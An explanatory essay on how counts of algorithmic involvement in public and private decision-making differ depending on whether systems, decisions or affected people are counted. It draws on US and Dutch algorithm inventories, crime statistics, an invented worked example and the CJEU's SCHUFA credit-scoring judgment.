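# Counting algorithmic involvement by systems, decisions or affected people

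## What is being counted, and why the totals differ

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers use algorithms to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a treatment or a job interview. An algorithm here is any procedure that turns facts about a case into a score or a result. Engineers train some algorithms on past data, while others are rules that someone wrote by hand. Sometimes the result is the decision, and sometimes an official weighs a score against the rest of the file before deciding.

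Algorithmic involvement is hard to put into one number because the total depends on the unit of count, which is usually systems, decisions or people. Governments publish inventories of the systems they use, online platforms file records of their moderation decisions, and researchers estimate how many people are exposed to a technology. The totals can differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and one can fall in a year when another rises.

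Totals also depend on what qualifies as algorithmic involvement. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, define automated decision-making to include cases where the machine only produces information and a human bases a decision on it, in whole or in part. They contrast this with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which reserves its higher standards for decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The broad definition is safer for counting, because under the narrow one an agency could remove its entire caseload from the figures by having a clerk confirm each score with a click. Algorithmic involvement therefore means that an algorithm makes a decision or supplies a score, flag or recommendation that someone uses in making it. The drawback is that a score the clerk barely glances at counts the same as one that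 settles the case.

### From vendor to person

Suppose a vendor trains a model to predict which patients will need extra care after they leave hospital, and 300 hospitals buy it and put it to use. Each hospital's use of the model for one purpose is a deployment, so this one model has 300 deployments. Staff at each hospital run the model on their patients and decide, case by case, who gets a follow-up nurse. Each recorded outcome about one case is a decision. An affected person is a distinct individual about whom someone made at least one algorithmically shaped decision in the period, so a patient who goes into hospital twice in a year may be the subject of two decisions but counts as one affected person.

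Anyone can count at any of these links. The answer might be one vendor, one model, 300 deployments, 600,000 decisions or 500,000 people, and all of these would be correct. The mistake is to use a number from one link as though it came from another. The word "system" makes this easy to do because it can mean the vendor's product, the model, the deployment, or what the US government calls a use case, a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, worked with files in which each row is one use case. They found two rows titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", from different bureaus of the Justice Department, which count as one product but two use cases.

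The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act as it stood in May 2026, defines a "provider" as roughly the body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" as a body that uses one under its authority. The list has 68 terms but no entry for a decision or an affected person, although one of the other definitions mentions affected persons in passing. A statistician who wants to count decisions or affected people therefore has to supply a definition.

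The upstream links are also more complicated than the hospital example suggests. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Starting from 36 large model developers, they traced relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and they conclude that the structure is more a network with loops than a line. The hospital vendor may itself rent a general-purpose model from a bigger firm. If fifty vendors rent the same one, it could be counted as fifty models or as one.

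A single tool can also be counted as several systems. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring tools that combine a résumé parser, a matching algorithm, a ranking system and a cut-off threshold, often from several vendors. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have such tools audited for bias every year, but Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that it is unclear which of these components make up "the automated tool". Decisions are similarly hard to count. An applicant may receive a score, then a flag, then a human ruling, and a record-keeper could enter that as one decision or three.

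### Totals and shares

A raw total is a simple count, such as 600,000 decisions or 300 deployments, whereas a share divides that count by a denominator. The decision share is the number of decisions with algorithmic involvement divided by all decisions of the same kind, including those people made without an algorithm. If an agency's algorithmic decisions double from one year to the next, the algorithm may have taken over work that staff used to do, or the agency may have had twice as many applicants. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing the total number of decisions in each year.

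The denominator tends to be missing. An inventory of AI systems leaves out systems that don't use AI. A log written by the software contains only the cases the software touched, so a share computed from that log is always 100%.

Crash counts for self-driving cars pose the same problem. Companies must report certain crashes to the US road-safety regulator, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a fleet that covers more miles has more chances to crash, however well it drives. Crash counts alone therefore can't show which fleets are more dangerous. The paper makes this point under the heading "The Denominator Defines the Question", and it also applies to algorithmic involvement, where the denominator is decisions, institutions or people instead of miles.

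The choice of unit can change a trend as well as a level. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database of AI incidents for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. They estimated that these records represented two instances of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, because a few of the later records each described many cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns: "Equal record weighting must not be read as equal affected populations."

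Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to start every such count by asking how many events occurred, among which subjects, with which exposure and in what period. The subjects can be people, systems, conversations or deployments, as long as the analyst says which. They add that for most AI harms, exposure figures do not exist or are not public, and that we rarely know "how many decisions are automated".

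### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers so that no data are missing. It covers a single year in a country of 4 million people. One vendor's model runs in 300 institutions, which each make 2,000 decisions, concerning 500,000 people in total. Another 40 institutions have each built their own model and make 500 decisions each, concerning 20,000 people in total. One institution runs an automated screen that checks every payment by 1 million account holders, who make an average of 50 payments each. The remaining 260 institutions use no algorithm.

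| Group | Models | Institutions | Decisions | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vendor's model | 1 | 300 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| In-house models | 40 | 40 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Automated screen | 1 | 1 | 50,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| No algorithm | 0 | 260 | 1,380,000 | unknown |
| Whole country | 42 | 601 | 52,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

Each institution with an algorithm uses it for one purpose, so institutions and deployments coincide in the first three rows. From those figures an honest statistician could publish any of these:

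| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Models in use | 1 + 40 + 1 | 42 |
| Deployments | 300 + 40 + 1 | 341 |
| Institutions that use an algorithm | 341 ÷ 601 | 57% |
| Decision share without the screen | 620,000 ÷ 2,000,000 | 31% |
| Decision share with the screen | 50,620,000 ÷ 52,000,000 | 97% |
| Share of the population affected | 1,000,000 to 1,520,000 ÷ 4,000,000 | 25% to 38% |

Most institutions use an algorithm, but without the screen, fewer than a third of decisions involve one, because the institutions without algorithms make more decisions. They make about 5,300 each, compared with 2,000 at the vendor's customers and 500 at institutions with in-house models. A survey that asks institutions whether they use AI and counts each one equally would not show this difference.

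The screen has the opposite effect. Without it, the share of institutions still rounds to 57% (340 out of 600), but the share of decisions drops from 97% to 31%. Which decision share to use depends on whether a payment check and a ruling on a benefit claim are decisions of the same kind, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

A different group or system also dominates each count. In-house models are 95% of all the models but account for only 0.04% of the algorithmic decisions. The vendor's product is one of the 42 models and accounts for 88% of deployments. The screen is a single deployment but accounts for almost 99% of the algorithmic decisions. Regulators who work down lists ordered by different counts will therefore start in quite different places.

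A year later, the forty institutions have replaced their own models with the vendor's, and 100 institutions that had no algorithm have bought it too. The number of models falls from 42 to 2, while the number of deployments rises from 341 to 441. If the 100 newcomers are of average size for their group, the decision share excluding the screen rises from 31% to about 58%. A headline saying that 95% of the country's models had disappeared would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that the use of algorithms had fallen.

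The length of the period can affect the count of decisions much more than the count of people. In one month the screen makes about 4 million checks, a twelfth of the annual 50 million. But if most account holders pay for something every week, nearly all of the 1 million are checked at least once in that month, so the monthly count of people may be almost the same as the annual one.

### How far the groups overlap

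The result for people is a range because the table gives the size of each group but not how much the groups overlap. A patient at a hospital that uses the vendor's model may also hold an account that the screen checks, in which case she belongs in both rows but should be counted once.

Two limits hold whatever the overlap. The number of affected people cannot be smaller than the largest group, which is the 1 million account holders. It equals 1 million if everyone in the two smaller groups also has an account, and that gives 25% of the population. At the other extreme, nobody is in two groups, the three simply add up to 1.52 million, and the share is 38%. With *A*, *B* and *C* for the groups and bars for their sizes:

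max(|*A*|, |*B*|, |*C*|) ≤ people affected ≤ |*A*| + |*B*| + |*C*|

If the sum on the right were larger than the population, the upper limit would be the population instead. Limits of this type are called Fréchet inequalities, and they can't be made tighter using group sizes alone, because both extremes are possible.

Placing the share more precisely within this range requires matching the records of different institutions person by person. If membership of one group had no bearing on membership of another, the share would be 1 − (0.875 × 0.995 × 0.75), or about 35%, but there is little reason to assume that. People who deal with one institution often deal with others, which lowers the share towards 25%. Some services exist for people whom others turn away, which raises it.

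The 500,000 in the first row is a count of distinct people only if somebody removed the duplicates among the 300 hospitals and offices. If each had simply reported its own number of clients, the sum would count a client of two hospitals twice, so it too would be an upper limit.

The share also depends on the denominator. The 25% to 38% is a share of all 4 million residents. If only 2 million of them faced any decision of this sort during the year, the same affected people would make up 50% to 76% of that group. Both are shares of people, so a reader cannot tell which one is meant unless the population is stated.

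### The same choice in crime figures

Official statisticians have long faced this problem. According to *Crime and criminal justice statistics* (2024), a guide from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, most jurisdictions count offences in their police figures. A couple count cases, which may include several offences from one event, and some count investigations, which may include a series of cases. If a killer murders two people in one incident, the police may record one offence and two victims. If a robber also kills someone, 33 of the jurisdictions that report to Eurostat count both crimes and five count only the more serious one. Most jurisdictions count a person again each time that person returns to the police or the courts in the same year.

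Totals also depend on when in the process an event is recorded. In *The Effect of Counting Rules on Cross-National Comparisons of Homicide*, Buil-Gil, Pina-Sánchez and Aebi (2026) examined police figures from 41 European countries over 25 years and compared them with health authorities' figures for deaths. Countries that record a homicide when someone first reports it have counts about 13% to 15% higher than countries that wait until the investigation is under way or over. Homicide is the crime that researchers usually trust most for comparisons. Buil-Gil and colleagues trace the worry about such differences to 1832.

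Alphonse de Candolle argued that differences in recording made comparisons between countries nearly impossible.

Crime statisticians use several units, with rules for each. Under the questionnaire that Eurostat shares with the United Nations, countries should count an offender once in the total number of persons, but separately for each offence in tables about offences. To follow what happens between arrest and conviction, Eurostat prefers to count persons, because every stage of the system records them. To compare countries, it divides crimes by population, since raw counts "can hardly ever be compared".

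That last figure is a rate of crimes per resident, and rates need careful reading when many events involve the same people. The invented country has 12.7 algorithmic decisions per resident, yet at least 62% of its residents had none. Eurostat expects few offenders to appear in more than one case in a year, so for crime the gap between cases and persons should usually be modest. The gap is much larger for a screen that checks each person fifty times.

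### Three positions

Some would count systems because institutions buy, audit and switch off deployments, so a list of them shows where someone could step in. Others would count decisions because a tool that staff open twice a year should count for less than one that handles a million cases, and because only decisions can be compared with the decisions humans make alone. Still others would count people because people bear the consequences, and fifty checks on one account holder still involve only one person.

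Totals differ partly because people disagree about whether a vendor's model used by 300 institutions should count once or 300 times. Any flaw in the model is shared by all 300, which is a reason to count it once, but each institution's staff may use it differently, which is a reason to count each use separately. People also disagree about whether an automated payment check that nobody notices should add as much to a total as the refusal of a benefit. The hardest disagreement is about human influence, because an official who overrules the score every week and one who has never departed from it produce the same number of deployments, decisions and affected people.

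## The case for counting systems

People who keep registers of algorithms count systems because each entry is something that an identifiable office can act on. Every algorithm in use at a public body has an owner. Somebody signed the contract or wrote the code, and somebody can test it, correct it or switch it off. Nobody can switch off a decision that an official has already made, and the person it concerned cannot repair the model behind it.

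The US federal government attaches rules to its inventory of AI use cases, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects from agencies every year. In memorandum M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, broadly AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision with significant effects. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had until April 2026 to make such uses comply or stop them. The Biden administration's rules were similar. According to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), an official guide, agencies had to stop using any system that still lacked the required safeguards after 1 December 2024, and the inventory showed who had an extension or a waiver. It is hard to see how anyone could set such a deadline for decisions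 or people.

Auditors can also check a list of systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories that agencies submitted for fiscal 2022. Some contained duplicates, and two agencies had listed things that they later decided were not AI. The Small Business Administration told the auditors that it had no AI use cases. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had some, and its inspector general was calling for better classification of the high-impact ones. The inventories were flawed, but an agency can correct an error once an auditor has identified the entry that contains it.

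The list needs no personal data either. Counting distinct people requires matched records, which are themselves a privacy risk. The 2025 US inventory file held almost no personal data. Its one sensitive column contained contact addresses, mostly those of federal scientists, and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a searchable copy of the file, omits that column.

People outside government can use the list because it is safe to publish. A resident, for example, can look up a fraud-detection tool even if it has never flagged her. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025) describes the Netherlands' register as primarily a means of transparency towards citizens, with a growing role for supervisors and researchers.

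### The US inventory for 2025

Agencies reported 3,611 individual use cases for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They designated 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

It would be natural to read 3,611 as the number of AI systems that civilian agencies run. But agencies list uses that they are still developing or buying, pilots, uses in full operation, and uses that they have retired since the previous inventory. AI Analytics gives the breakdown by stage, from which the number of blanks follows by subtraction:

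| Stage | Use cases |
|---|---:|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage given | 338 |
| Total | 3,611 |

Only 29% of the entries are listed as deployed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of entries with a known stage are in pilot or pre-deployment, which matches the table (1,919 of 3,273). Excluding retired entries raises this share to 65%.

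Entries with no stage have already caused a counting error. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) says that 1,818 use cases "have been deployed or piloted", but the deployed and pilot rows add up to 1,480. The difference of 338 equals the number of entries with no stage. The higher figure seems to come from subtracting the pre-deployment and retired entries from the total and treating everything left as live.

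The choice of denominator also matters within a register. AI Analytics reports that only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses have an established process for appeals, and that agencies gave no answer for 317. But OMB requires an answer only for high-impact uses in full deployment, and some of the 445 have not reached that stage, so not all of them belong in the denominator. Brookings looked only at deployed uses and still found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Only a list of systems makes this criticism possible, since a log of decisions would not show which tools had never had an impact assessment.

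### Two growth rates, and NASA

Government Executive and Global Government Forum both report that the inventory grew by 105% in a year, while Brookings reports 69%. The growth rates differ because Brookings uses a different total for 2024. All three give the same total for 2025.

Agencies had to submit their 2024 lists by 16 December. The next day, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies, and FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reported the same figure. OMB kept adding late submissions, and by 23 January its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) showed 2,133 use cases from 41 agencies. The additional 376 came from the Justice Department (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). The 105% figure therefore compares a nearly complete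 list with one that lacked the Justice Department, and 69% is the better figure.

Late submissions affect the count of risky uses even more. The December page had 227 uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety, the category that "high-impact" replaced. The January page had 351, and all 124 additions came from Justice. The count then rose to 445, which is nearly double the December figure but 27% above the January one.

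Sources also disagree about how many agencies took part in 2025. Brookings and AI Analytics say 41, while Government Executive and Global Government Forum say 56, and none of them explains the gap. Most likely, 15 agencies sent OMB something but had no individual use cases to list, since an agency that uses no AI still has to notify OMB. The count of 41 matches the previous year's, but the list of agencies changed. Brookings found nine agencies reporting for the first time in 2025, so at least nine of the previous year's 41 must have dropped off.

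NASA's figures make the trend harder to interpret. The agency listed 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much, but that it had begun to include research and development uses it had previously left out. GAO's review supports this, because NASA had already reported 390 use cases for fiscal 2022. The apparent growth in NASA's use of AI by 2025 is therefore 9% if measured from 2022 and more than twentyfold if measured from 2024.

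The number of entries from the Department of Energy has fluctuated in the same way. The department reported 117 for fiscal 2022 and roughly 180 in 2023, and attributed the increase to clearer guidance, according to FedScoop's *Increase in Energy's reported AI uses reflects 'enhanced' guidance from White House*. The number fell to 79 in 2024 and rose to 340 in 2025.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
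|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From the December 2024 total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| From the January 2025 total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| The same, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
| The same, without NASA or Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |

Leaving out the agencies with the fastest growth will lower any growth rate, so each omission needs a reason. NASA's own account provides a reason for leaving it out. The case for leaving out Energy is weaker, because its past swings suggest but do not prove a reporting effect in 2025.

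Another approach is to track a fixed group of agencies. GAO (2025) did this for 11 agencies and found that their use cases rose 94%, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Over the same period the government-wide total tripled, from 710 to 2,133. Fixing the group removes the effect of agencies joining the list, but not the effect of new instructions, which apply to every agency in it. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the growth in 2025 probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

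### What OMB counts as one

OMB has to tell agencies where one use case ends and the next begins. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) uses the scenario as the unit of counting, so an agency should list a product twice if it serves two purposes, and could list three products as a single entry if they serve the same purpose.

The guidance lets agencies report 20 common uses in consolidated form, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents, generating code, sorting email and unlocking a phone by face recognition. An agency can report each of these once, even if many of its offices do it. Every other use needs an individual entry, and so does any high-impact use, even one on the common list. An agency that is unsure whether to include a use should include it. The guidance excludes basic and applied research, unless the aim is a tool for the agency itself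 or the AI already controls or significantly influences outcomes for individuals.

Consolidating common uses makes sense, because an inventory with a line for every office that transcribes its meetings would be too long to read. But it leaves much of the most widespread use of AI out of the headline total. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for instance, lists individual and consolidated uses separately, and the headline total of 3,611 includes only individual uses. At a FedScoop conference, an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each reported giving at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot. Such an agency can report drafting documents with the chatbot as one line on the consolidated list, which the total excludes, while a pilot that a handful of analysts are trying out gets its own line on the main list.

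Common products do reach the main list as well, some of them many times. Government Executive found 102 entries that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, and 25 that use Anthropic's Claude. The Copilot entries are just under 3% of the inventory, so merging them into one would lower the total only to 3,510. But the Copilot brand covers several products, which agencies use for different things, so one entry would be too few for most purposes. There may also be more than 102 Copilot entries. Brookings notes that most entries for 2025 give no details about how the tool was developed, although OMB asks whether it came from a vendor and which one.

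OMB lists more than twenty fields for an ordinary use case and nine more for high-impact ones in full deployment. Agencies must state the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the data behind it, and whether it involves personal information or uses demographic variables. None of the fields records how many decisions the AI contributes to in a year, or how many people those decisions concern. The Department of Veterans Affairs has high-impact entries for a call-centre voice bot and for summarising clinical data. Each adds one to the total, however many veterans call or become patients.

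One agency, the Department of Energy, has gone a little further. Its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a consolidated list that gives estimated licence counts for each category of use across the department. These counts measure scale, distinguishing a tool for fifty people from one for ten thousand. But a licence only entitles a member of staff to use the software. Some holders never open it, others use it all day, and an employee may hold licences for several tools. Licence counts therefore describe how far AI has spread among officials and can't be converted into a number of decisions or affected people.

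### Splitting and merging in the Netherlands

The Dutch government launched a public register of algorithms in 2022. It covers algorithms in general, including rules that people wrote by hand, and is open to ministries, provinces, municipalities, water authorities and police. The Ministry of the Interior counted 675 descriptions on 1 January 2025. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,421 in April 2026, more than twice as many.

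The Dutch finance ministry's reports to parliament can help show how much of that is new use, because they give both the number of algorithms its services have and the number they have published. In February 2024, the tax authority had identified 77 algorithms with an impact on citizens or organisations and published two of them (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2024). By June 2025, it had identified 84 and published 35 (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2025). The public register therefore listed more than seventeen times as many of the tax authority's algorithms as before, while the number the authority had identified rose by 9%.

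The same letter shows how a total can fall before publication. The tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 algorithms, grouping them where that seemed appropriate, and had published 35 entries. Grouping alone can account for this drop of about a tenth. If the remaining 45 algorithms are reduced in the same proportion, the 84 will become about 75 entries, although the ministry warns that some may never go into operation.

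Merging had a much larger effect at the office that pays childcare, rent and health-care benefits. In 2024 its list had 75 algorithms that affected people, 66 that it might publish for other reasons and 43 that fell under an exemption. The 2025 figures were 26, 20 and zero. The ministry describes the 26 as clustered and does not explain the other changes. The public register did not show that the list had shrunk from 184 to 46, because the office's published entries stayed at five.

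Dutch customs grouped its algorithms by area of enforcement. This probably makes the register easier to read, since a trader cares about how customs selects goods for inspection, not about each component of the selection. It is less convenient for an auditor, because if one entry covers six algorithms and customs withdraws one of them, the count stays the same and the description may too. The argument for counting systems is that someone can act on each of them, which suggests that an entry should cover the smallest thing its owner could correct or withdraw separately. In practice this is usually a deployment. A vendor's model would then have one entry for each institution that uses it, and each institution would answer for its own entry.

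Each organisation in the Dutch register publishes its own descriptions, and the dashboard adds them up by organisation, so a product that ten towns have bought can appear ten times. The dashboard's figures for municipalities that share staff suggest that this happens. Alphen-Chaam, Baarle-Nassau and Gilze en Rijen, which set up a joint civil service, have six entries each. Blaricum, Eemnes and Laren, which did the same, have two each, and Achtkarspelen and Tytsjerksteradiel, which pool staff, have five each. Shared staff using shared software would produce this pattern, but equal numbers do not prove that the tools are identical, and the twos could easily be coincidence. If the first three municipalities do use the same six tools, the register holds 18 entries for six products.

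The United Kingdom keeps a smaller register, with 125 records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in for each tool. The Dutch register has eleven times as many records, for a country with about a quarter of the population, partly because its scope is wider. The British requirement applies mainly to central government, and to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. The Dutch register includes hundreds of local bodies, and more than half of its descriptions are in a category called "other algorithms", which are neither high-risk nor impactful. Excluding these leaves 694 that might resemble the British records, still more than five times as many. It is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the remaining gap comes from use and how much from scope or effort.

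### Diligence in reporting

A sceptic can argue that a register measures little beyond how diligently organisations report. The Dutch municipal figures give this some support. Asten, a town of about 17,000 people, has 13 entries, while Breda, roughly ten times its size, has two. Maastricht and Zwolle have joined the register but published nothing. Asten is very unlikely to use more algorithms than these cities, and it is much more likely that somebody in its town hall took reporting seriously. Ranking municipalities by number of algorithms would then put the most open ones at the top and make them look the worst.

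A related problem is that labels have consequences. FedScoop reports that several US agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for high-impact uses, adding detail or, in some cases, removing the label. Another 110 entries are listed as uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not. Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Under the 2024 rules, it was enough for the AI to "significantly influence" the outcome, a test closer to the broad definition of algorithmic involvement. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that whether AI is part of the decision-making process is much easier to determine.

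Register-keepers can reply that several of these faults come from the registers' design and that they know how to fix them. A permanent identifier for each entry would distinguish new uses from renamed ones. OMB requires one and bars agencies from reusing the identifier of a retired use. But agencies can delete the column from the versions they publish, and some don't maintain identifiers at all. Brookings therefore had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for little more than 1,000 of the 2,133 entries in the 2024 list. Of the matched entries, 207 had the rights or safety label in 2024, and 175 of those became high-impact. The published files don't show what happened to the other 144 of the 351 entries with that label. Agencies may have retired, renamed or dropped them.

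Counting systems by start date would help measure the trend. OMB already asks when each use went into operation or began as a pilot, so an analyst could assign a tool to the year it started instead of the year it was listed. Many of the roughly 180 uses that the Energy Department reported in 2023 had begun development or acquisition since 2017, and a count by start date would spread them over those years. This method is also biased, because it leaves out systems that agencies retired before listing them. Counts for the early years are therefore too low, and growth since then looks steeper than it was.

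Fields for the vendor, the product and the underlying model would settle the dispute over whether to split or merge entries, or at least make it harmless. An analyst could then count Copilot once to estimate how far a single flaw might spread, and 102 times to count the uses that need a responsible official. OMB asks for the vendor's name but not the model's, and the vendor field is of limited use because most entries lack information about how the tool was developed.

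The most valuable addition to the register would be a field for volume, so that readers could tell a pilot from a tool that handles a million cases. The field would give the number of cases the system handles in a year and, where the owner knows it, the number of distinct people. Broad ranges would be enough and would preserve the register's privacy advantage, because an agency can publish that a tool scores between 10,000 and 100,000 claims a year without revealing anything about a claimant. The Energy Department's licence estimates show that an agency can gather similar figures, though it would have to collect these from case records instead of software contracts.

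These fields don't help with unlisted systems, whose volume and vendor are missing too. Finding such systems requires an outsider with access to contracts and software. In 2025, the Dutch state secretary responsible for the register asked the central government's audit service to test how good and how complete the entries are. In the same letter, he declined, for the time being, to make registration a legal duty.

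## The case for counting decisions

An algorithm affects people only when someone runs it on a case. A tool that staff have stopped using still counts as one system in a register, even though it no longer contributes to any decisions. Measuring how much influence algorithms have therefore requires looking at the cases in which they are used.

Counting decisions shows how much systems are used, which registers do not record, and lets an analyst turn an error rate into a number of errors. If 2% of scores are badly wrong, a pilot that scores 200 benefit claims produces four bad scores, while a national programme that scores 2 million produces 40,000.

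Decisions also have a natural denominator, the total number of decisions an office makes. Suppose an office rules on 100,000 claims a year, and its staff consult the same tool for 5,000 of them in the first year, 30,000 in the second and 80,000 in the third. The register shows one system throughout, while the share of decisions involving the tool rises from 5% to 80%. The share of people affected would rise too, but it reaches 100% once everyone who deals with the office has had one decision involving the tool that year, and it stays there even if staff use the tool for more of the remaining decisions.

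All of this assumes that people agree on what one decision is.

### A loan, step by step

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications in a year. A credit bureau supplies a score for each applicant. The lender's software refuses the 2,000 applicants with the lowest scores, and nobody looks at their files. It passes the other 8,000 to loan officers with a recommendation, and flags 400 of them as possible fraud. The officers approve 6,000 loans and refuse 2,000. Over the next year, the lender re-scores every borrower monthly, and its software changes the terms of 600 loans as a result.

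| Step recorded as a decision | Number |
|---|---:|
| Fraud flag | 400 |
| Change of terms after a re-score | 600 |
| Recommendation to a loan officer | 8,000 |
| Bureau's score | 10,000 |
| Approval or refusal | 10,000 |
| Monthly re-score | 72,000 |

A record-keeper who entered every step would report 101,000 decisions arising from 10,000 applications.

The same lender's automated share also varies with what counts as a decision. If only approvals and refusals count, software alone made 2,000 of 10,000 decisions, or 20%. Including the 600 changes of terms raises the share to 25%. Including all the monthly re-scores instead raises it to 90% (74,000 of 82,000). Algorithmic involvement in the broad sense is 100% in each case, because the bureau scored everybody.

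The least bad rule is probably to count one decision for each outcome that settles a request or changes someone's position, and to store the scores, flags and recommendations as facts about that decision. The lender would then have 10,600 decisions, with the re-scores that changed nothing counted separately as checks. But if a fraud flag holds up an application for three weeks and the officer then approves it, the log shows the approval but not the delay, unless someone also recorded the flag.

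French law on public bodies also lends some support to counting decisions. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) describes a right to an explanation of any administrative decision about an individual that officials based on an algorithm. On request, the public body must disclose how, and how much, the algorithm contributed. A log kept for answering such requests would have one entry per decision, with a note of the algorithm's part in it. The right does not extend to private lenders.

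### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

EU data protection law divides the loan differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the source of the narrow definition of automated decision-making, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

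The regulation does not define "decision". Edwards and Veale found help only in a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, which says that a decision may include a "measure". They asked whether sending someone a targeted advert would qualify. An advert binds nobody and can be ignored, but showing adverts for help with criminal arrests only to people with Black-sounding names could harm a whole group, even if no single advert had much effect on anyone. They also thought that very few systems made decisions without human involvement, and that even fewer made significant decisions that way. On that reading, a national count of Article 22 decisions would be small and would exclude the 8,000 applications that reached a loan officer.

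A dispute over a credit score then led the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), to consider what counts as a decision. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already a decision.

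*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court considered the article's three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse loan applications from consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

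Under the narrower reading, the score would have been a preparatory act, and only the lender would have made a decision. The Court rejected this reading because it would leave a gap in protection. The bureau knows how it produced the score but would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain it, while the lender might have had that duty but generally lacks the information. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties fall on the bureau and not just on the lender. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether German law provides an exemption.

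### Counting at the bureau and at the lender

On the narrower reading, the invented lender would report its 2,000 automatic refusals as solely automated decisions, and the bureau would report none. After the judgment, the bureau may have to report as many as 10,000, one for each score. Adding this to the lender's 2,000 would give 12,000 automated decisions on 10,000 applications, because the lender and the bureau would both count each application that was automatically refused. A statistician should therefore publish the two counts side by side or count at only one of the two firms.

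The bureau can't count its decisions from its own records. It knows how many scores it sold, but whether a score is a decision depends on how the buyer uses it. One bank may refuse everyone below a cut-off, while another treats the score as one factor among many. If the second bank adopts the first bank's cut-off, the bureau's total jumps even though the bureau has changed nothing. Whether good scores count is also debatable, since the evidence about refusals concerned low ones. The Court's phrase "determining role" in granting credit seems to cover both. Counting only the scores that led to automatic refusal would give 2,000 decisions for this lender instead of 10,000.

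A lender's files are a better source than a credit bureau's for counting the share of decisions that involve an algorithm. They cover every application the lender ruled on, including any that arrived without a bureau score, and they show the outcome. The bureau's files, like any log written by the software, leave out everyone the bureau has not scored. But they can show that the same applicant tried five lenders in a month, while each lender would record only one application.

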